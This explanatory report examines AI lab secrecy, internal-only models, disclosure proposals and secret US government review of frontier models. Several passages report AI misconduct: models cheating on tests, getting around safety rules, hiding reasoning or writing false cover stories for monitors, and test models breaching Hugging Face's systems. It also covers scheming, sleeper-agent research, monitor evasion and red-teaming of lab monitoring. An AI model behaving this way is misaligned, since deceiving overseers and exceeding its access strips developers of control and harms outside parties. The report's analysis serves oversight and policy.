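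A rival that hears of a success can also learn where to look. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to "forcing", a neglected part of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, after it heard about the pair's work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied the allegations about the proof's origins. By its own account, OpenAI had assigned agents to every version of the problem and concentrated on Navier–Stokes after they solved a simpler one. It said that nobody involved had seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

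### Rivals who want to slow down

In the models discussed so far, knowledge of a rival has mostly looked like a reason to race, but it can also help rivals stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Altman and other industry leaders voiced support. A company might agree but still fear that its rivals would carry on.

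Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can at any time change how fast they develop capabilities. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high so that safety can catch up. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

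Suppose the firms' profits grow by 4% a year if both race and by 2% if both keep pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster while racing is constant, they prefer that both keep pace only when that risk is at least 2% a year. This assumes the firms care only about their own profits, and the threshold would be lower if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its latest model for a time before deploying it. Pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model in which each firm would stop if the other did, but cannot immediately see whether the other has stopped. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

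This result differs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. When firms can keep adjusting, each can threaten to speed up if the other does. They can do this only if they can see what the other is doing. Revealing capabilities could therefore help sustain an agreement between laboratories, but without any prospect of one, it may only prompt rivals to try to catch up.

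### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, disclosed OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the later stages of its training, and lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is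 usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct fragment rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific goal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards before each step up.

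Within two days, outsiders had used the data to find that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Competitors could see this too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures "at a real cost to itself".

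Anthropic responded publicly by matching OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Nobody outside the company can know yet whether OpenAI's figures also led Anthropic to speed up.

The two curves don't show which company is ahead, because each company measured its models on its own private code. The companies also divide text differently. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 fragments and the other into 130. Their average losses per fragment would be 1.00 and 0.77, a difference as large as that between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing new mathematics. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word, so a naive comparison would place them much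 closer to any fixed limit. A rival can therefore learn how fast the other company is improving but not the size of the gap between them, which matters most in the race models.

Perplexity also does not reflect what a model learns later in training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this might be more dangerous.

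An agreement would need someone to check the scores without passing one company's methods to another. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which Anthropic had already said it planned to do, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, shows how this can work. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. A rival has to trust METR's judgement, but that is easier than trusting a competitor's.

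OpenAI has not arranged such a check for its own claim of restraint. Altman and Brockman wrote in their November essay that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier. If rivals first heard of the pause two months later, they could not have matched it at the time.

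## AI models kept inside the company that built them

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Outsiders can't measure it directly because they can use only the public model. But since 2025, AI companies have sometimes revealed part of the gap by announcing what an unreleased model had done.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. The model was separate from GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. In a thread that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, OpenAI's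 Alexander Wei wrote that the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability "for several months".

A year later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One of them was an unreleased model more capable than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, 2026).

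The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, predicts where the zeta function equals zero, and the locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros are where Riemann predicted, up from the previous best of 41.6%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a complete proof that he had found with an unreleased Claude.

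The public could not use the model but could check its proof. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running the whole proof through Lean and the parts it depends on through a second, independently written checker. Both finished by the next day and found no errors. This is much better evidence of capability than a company's reported score for its own model, though it doesn't show how much computing or human guidance the model needed.

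Anthropic's staff knew about the proof several days before anyone else. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof late on a Sunday and messaged Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to ask about announcing it. Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, and Alpöge announced the proof on Friday.

Companies tend to describe the gap between their internal and public models in months, but a delay of the same length hides a larger difference in capability when models improve faster. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model four months ahead of the public one can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long (2^(4/7)). If the doubling time were halved, a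 model with the same four-month lead could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long.

### Staff who want some models to stay inside

Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources said these models were far stronger than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning makes models better at cheating on tests, sometimes by getting around safety rules. Some models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, so even the developer may be mistaken about what its model is doing.

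Some of the staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want their companies to stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

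It's hard to know how common these views are, because the sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many favour each remedy. But Anthropic, in its reply, identifies a real problem with keeping such models for internal use only. If a model can deceive the people monitoring it, refusing to sell it protects customers but not the company's own code, research or later models.

### The case for keeping a model inside

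Criminals can use a public model as easily as anyone else. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, mostly argues against holding models back, but it accepts that delaying the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It also says that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders. If refusals work well enough, the developer can withhold the dangerous skill and release the rest, as Anthropic later did with the public version of its Mythos model.

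Delaying public release can also give defenders time. AI Frontiers calls the period between internal use and release an "adaptation buffer", during which security companies could use a new model to find and repair flaws. The buffer is useful only if defenders get access to the model or its findings. A company that uses a model for months without telling anyone gains a lead but gives hospitals and banks no extra time to prepare.

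A more commercial reason is to prevent rivals from using distillation, which means training one model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. A rival can do this by sending the stronger model a large number of questions and saving the answers. It doesn't need the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so protecting them from theft doesn't prevent distillation. If the developer never releases the model, rivals have no answers to collect. The developer can also distil its best model into a cheaper one and sell only that.

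*Beware delaying public deployment* says the biggest drawback of public release may be that it speeds up other companies' AI research, partly through distillation, in which they train their own models on the released model's outputs. Preventing such copying protects the public if the copy would have weaker safeguards, but mostly protects the developer's profits if the copy would merely be cheaper.

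Theft is a weaker reason to keep a model internal. A developer that sells access to a model can keep the weights on its own servers, and thieves can attack those servers whether or not the model is on sale. AI Frontiers points out that a country that wanted to lead in AI, rather than follow a few months behind, would have to steal models before their release. The research institute RAND defines five levels of security, the highest of which should stop the world's best attackers. Google said that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second level. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Hiding a model's existence might make thieves less likely to look for it, but the developer would still need good security.

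### What AI researchers expected

Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to withhold models that can do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release such models, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers. Three of those six thought it would vary by company.

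Twelve of the 25 gave competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy. Ten mentioned limited computing, because a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Safety came up less often. Only six talked about preventing the technology from spreading, and that count includes fear of distillation. But ten said that companies would need to release models to earn revenue and satisfy investors. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

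These proportions are only a rough guide to opinion among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on self-improving AI. They used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

Some companies may be able to sell a model while reserving its use for frontier AI research for their own staff. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic has begun trying to block customers from using its models for this research. If the block works, only Anthropic's own researchers can use a model to build the next one.

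### When the risk is inside the company

The same post argues that a release decision may come too late to prevent the worst outcomes. In its simplified account, a company uses a new model internally for AI research, the model helps build a more capable successor, and the company releases the successor. If the successor has dangerous goals, the damage happens after release, but the cause may lie in the earlier model. Tests before release might not catch the problem, because a sufficiently capable model could behave well until it was in use.

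*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a similar danger from "scheming" models, which secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. If a company used one to automate its research, the model could gain access to more and more resources without anyone noticing. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed every safety test but misbehaved under specific conditions. The researchers had trained them to do this, so the experiment shows that tests can miss such behaviour but is not evidence that any company's internal models behave this way. The Hugging Face breach is more direct evidence that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company.

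Society may also lose time to prepare. If a company releases each improvement as it comes, people see fairly small changes and can adjust their security, laws and jobs. If it keeps four improvements inside and then releases the fifth, they have to deal with all five at once. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario discussed in *Beware delaying public deployment*, describes an extreme case in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI rapidly improving itself, while the public uses models months behind.

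Stix and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. A company that can automate the work of its best researchers may get further ahead of its rivals, and the larger its lead, the more it would lose by selling them the same tool. They think such a company could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders understood what was happening. This is the most speculative argument against secrecy, since it depends on how much automation would speed up AI research. Still, the researchers in the interview study raised power concentration and rapid progress in secret more often than any other concerns.

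AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can do nearly all AI research, it goes further and suggests that companies release them to the public before using them for research. This would give outsiders an early chance to find problems, but it would give criminals and rivals the same chance. The author is "far from confident" that policies that delay release do more harm than good.

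The recommendation depends on how much more people learn from using a model than from good information about it. The author believes that giving access to a few selected partners misses most of the benefits of release. That seems too pessimistic after Mythos Preview. Almost nobody could use the model, but outside testers and a long system card gave the public a fairly good idea of its hacking skill. A developer with a good reason to withhold a model can still provide much of the information people need.

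### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers should disclose about their internal models, under four headings. They would put general summaries in public reports and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They leave the exact division to developers for now, but their suggestions come out roughly like this:

| | Public summary | Confidential report |
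|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Where internal models are well ahead of public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill | Detailed figures for the computing that internal models use |
| Usage | The kinds of work the models do | Which parts of the training process they work on, and how independently |
| Safeguards | How the company trains models to behave well; an outline of its monitoring | How the monitoring works and how well it held up in tests |
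| Governance | Uses that the company bans; how staff can report problems | Who has access; details of audits |

The division between what the public is told and what only regulators are told mostly follows the reasons for secrecy. Publishing details of the monitoring could help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid it. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research might lead rivals to do the same. Neither reason applies to telling a competent regulator that can keep a secret. Some facts would reveal strategy only briefly, such as which public models an internal model is related to. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators these facts first and the public a little later.

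Charnock and colleagues single out four disclosures as especially useful and easy to provide: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, how much of the training process human experts review, and which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond. Under their proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer a regular report to an extra chapter in a system card because a company can use AI in its research for months without releasing anything.

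A developer could understate the risks in such a report, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because published statements leave a record that others can check later. This seems too generous, because they also list bad publicity, attention from regulators and help for competitors as possible drawbacks of disclosure, and each gives a company a reason to leave something out. They also mention that a company that has to publish what it finds may choose not to look very hard.

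Outside testing can reduce both problems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR has since assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice all cover the internal use of frontier models. The RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. The Code is voluntary and helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. The comparison below comes mostly from the clauses that Charnock and colleagues cite. New York's deadline for reporting incidents comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

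| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report about internal use | A public plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments | A public plan and summaries of the risks | How they use a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models |
| Who receives the details | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | State officials, in confidence | The EU's AI Office |
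| How often | Quarterly | Quarterly | In the report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both states require the public plan to cover the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, which matters mainly for this plan because the public never sees the quarterly summaries. As a result, the public can learn how a company says it manages internal models but not what a particular model can do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish redacted versions of their quarterly summaries, which would take little extra work because developers already have to write them.

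Neither California's law nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose, so a summary could perhaps satisfy the California law without mentioning that a model runs for days unsupervised.

Quarterly reporting may also be too slow. A developer could start using a new model the day after sending a summary, and California might not learn about it for almost three months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after first using it. The proposal to report any significant change immediately would fix this, but it would require a definition of "significant".

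*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different objection: many legal duties apply only when a company releases a model. California requires a transparency report at release, and New York will too. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for offering the most powerful models in Europe, and the US government has itself delayed some releases. These measures can hold up the public version while the company keeps using the model internally. Making developers liable for harm could have the same effect, because internal use rarely causes direct harm that someone could sue over.

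Legislators could fix this by applying similar duties to internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in 2025 and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. California's later law defines the term more narrowly. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before using a highly advanced model internally and share the card with selected staff and government agencies. Other industries offer a good precedent. AI Frontiers notes that a laboratory that handles dangerous germs has to follow safety rules even if it sells nothing.

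### Safety research that stays private

AI companies also keep some of their safety research unpublished, which is harder to justify than withholding a model. A better way to detect deception in a model would help every developer, and the public would benefit if they all used it.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 blog post, collects accounts from current and former staff at three companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risks. Leo Gao, who still worked at OpenAI, said that it published most of its research on those risks but conceded that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about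 generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, in which teams mainly weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

The post suggests several selfish motives for holding research back. A company might want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or hope to comply with a future law before its competitors can. It might also have found a safety method too expensive to use, and not want to be asked why it isn't using it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. If that is typical, the public will hear least about unsolved problems.

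Most unpublished work probably stays that way because writing a good paper takes time, and a small engineering improvement may not seem worth one. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some results. A description of how to bypass a public model's safeguards would help criminals, and some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a way to make models follow people's wishes and then made commercial chatbots possible.

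The evidence consists of only a few people's recollections and one newspaper report, all from 2025 or earlier. The author is confident that companies keep some safety research private but much less sure why. Outsiders can't tell how much of that research would have helped other developers. A study of self-driving cars offers some indirect evidence that the motive is selfish, because people in that industry told researchers they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

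One possible solution is for companies to share the research privately with each other. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for making models safer, so a company that discovered a dangerous behaviour and a way to prevent it could apparently warn the others but keep the fix to itself.

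## The US government's unpublished review of frontier models

In 2026 the US federal government began reviewing some frontier models before release, under rules that it showed to selected companies but did not publish. California, by contrast, has a public law requiring AI developers to report on their internal models, though it lets them do so in confidence.

### What the June order kept secret

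President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" that would measure how good AI models are at hacking and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision on this after consulting other officials.

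The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government could have the model for up to 30 days before those partners did, so the public might wait much longer than a month, although press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

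Giving the decision to the NSA may create a conflict of interest. As EternalBlue showed, the agency sometimes keeps software flaws for spying, and a model that is good at hacking could help it find many more. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate patches, so defenders should get some of the benefit. But the conditions on the government's use of a borrowed model belong in the framework. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use those 30 days to add to its stockpile of flaws.

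The government may also have started publishing fewer test results. Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

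### The letter that switched off two models

On 12 June, before the framework existed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, which had been on public sale for three days, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it. That included foreign citizens living in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

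Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously export without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign person was unprecedented.

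The government did not publish the letter, the reason for it or its legal basis. The public learned of the letter from Anthropic, which said officials were worried about a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Lawyers had to guess at the rest. Just Security correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act as the likely statute, but the power it described concerned weapons of mass destruction.

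Press reports and a reportedly leaked copy of the letter gave more details. By the end of June, Mayer Brown could identify the two powers Lutnick had cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Press accounts also said that an American company had alerted senior officials to the jailbreak. None of this explained why the government had restricted Anthropic's models but not similar ones.

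On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, according to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026). The institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policy, attributes both decisions to progress on safeguards and on addressing the risk of the models reaching foreign militaries. It does not say how much progress the department required.

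### Objections from lawyers and Congress

Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the power to do this. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that authority now. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, but companies had relied on the opinions for years.

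The firm also questions the use of a rule about named countries to restrict access by Canadians and everyone else. But it accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking skill. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires for emerging technologies. They wanted to see the technical tests behind the decision and to know whether other models had the same ability. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore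 access, and who would decide. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary, which makes the fear of informing an adversary a much weaker reason for silence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered some of these questions at a hearing in July. He testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Officials had reportedly paused CAISI's public reports.

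Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply equally to all. Anthropic's position was fairly similar. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the same process would also protect its competitors.

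Kessler added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the route in the June order. This makes it hard to believe that the route is really "voluntary". FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from another think tank, had already called the order a de facto licensing system. Its second example was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released only to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market by sending a letter.

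### What companies saw in August

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and officials went through it with companies the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

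Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes a review for closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. Her source said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". The second definition could matter a lot because the June order covers only hacking ability, while a national security risk could also include help with biological weapons.

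Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days, and officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible. A mix of administration officials will run the review. The models will be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. One leaked line reads "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted access to their model during the review. It could also refer to government employees, since the June order calls for protection against insiders when the government holds a model.

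On her reading, the review would cover a little internal deployment, but probably too late to matter much. A company that submits a nearly finished model may already have used it for months. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" and estimates that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. The export controls had a similar gap. They named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept using an unreleased successor. The institute wants developers to disclose any model that matches or beats their previous best, whatever its stage of development.

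The framework also appears to exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported the exemption on 5 August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, so checking it beforehand would be especially useful. But the open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to a voluntary American review. American developers of open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a delay, but customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have the government's approval.

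The UK's AI Security Institute provided much of the public's independent evidence about Mythos Preview. But Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it would, an American secrecy rule could remove one of the few outside checks on American companies.

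The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote on 13 October. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for it under freedom of information law and received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described it as "very partly" revealed. Reuters' report on the government's next AI safety announcement, in December, did not mention a release.

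### Reasons to classify the criteria

The June order doesn't explain why the benchmarking is classified, but there are some decent reasons. A foreign laboratory could learn from the tests which hacking skills American agencies fear most, and train its models in those skills. The tests might also expose intelligence. If one involved finding a flaw that the NSA was secretly exploiting, publishing the test would reveal the flaw. If officials set the threshold just above what Chinese hackers can already do, publishing it would show how much the Americans know about those hackers.

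Developers might also aim just below a published threshold. For example, a developer that knew a score of 70 made a model "covered" could hold its model at 69. If it knew only that the threshold was between 60 and 80, it would have to stay below 60 to be sure of avoiding a review, and would give up much more capability. The America First Policy Institute thinks the classified benchmarks could provide a threshold that developers can't game, as long as it applies to models at every stage of development.

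A developer that stays below the threshold by building a less dangerous model has served the rule's purpose. The problem is a developer that makes its model fail the test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying skill, and hiding the tasks prevents that better than hiding the score. The argument also fits awkwardly with a voluntary review, because developers who can decline the review have little reason to game the threshold unless refusing has serious consequences. The argument therefore gets stronger only as the review becomes less voluntary.

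### Hiding a test and hiding a rule

These reasons apply to the tests and perhaps to the threshold, but they don't justify hiding the rest of the framework, which the order did not classify. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official, asked about this, said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the framework should be secret.

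An adversary would gain much more from some parts of the review than from others:

| Part of the review | Status | Likely harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Classified | High, since they could reveal methods of attack |
| Score that makes a model "covered" | Classified, according to Axios | Moderate, since developers could aim below it |
| Kinds of model covered | Unpublished, partly leaked | Low |
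| How officials store models and log access | Unpublished, partly leaked | Low in outline, higher in detail |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Unpublished | Low |
| How a developer can challenge a decision | Unpublished, if a procedure exists | Very low |

The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish what the tests cover, who grades them and how a developer could appeal. Test designers also have a scientific reason to hide questions, since developers could otherwise train models on them. But if the criteria are secret too, nobody outside can check whether officials apply them consistently. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and some people suspected that the June letter singled the company out for that reason. Published criteria would have let outsiders compare Anthropic's models with those of its competitors.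 Without them, the government could not easily show that it had acted fairly, even if it had.

Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. A startup can ask the government whether its model is covered, but unlike a large competitor that attended the August meeting, it can't plan a launch around the procedure because it has never read it.

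People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI objected to the secrecy. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. Thierer worries that the government will have too much power over companies, while the nonprofit worries that it will have too little, and neither can find out who is right while the rules are secret.

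Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the work to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and has co-sponsored a bill to do so. That would address the NSA's conflict of interest but would not guarantee openness, since Commerce, a civilian department, sent the private letter to Anthropic. Requiring the government to publish the rules would probably achieve more than changing which agency does the work.

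On 9 September, 28 groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to release the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but says it has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The request for operational details may go a little too far, since knowing exactly how the government stores an unreleased model could help a thief. The rest would tell an adversary very little, and Congress needs it to write a law.

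### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement about how the companies would police themselves. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The agreement is voluntary, and "morally binding" seems to mean that nobody can enforce it in court.

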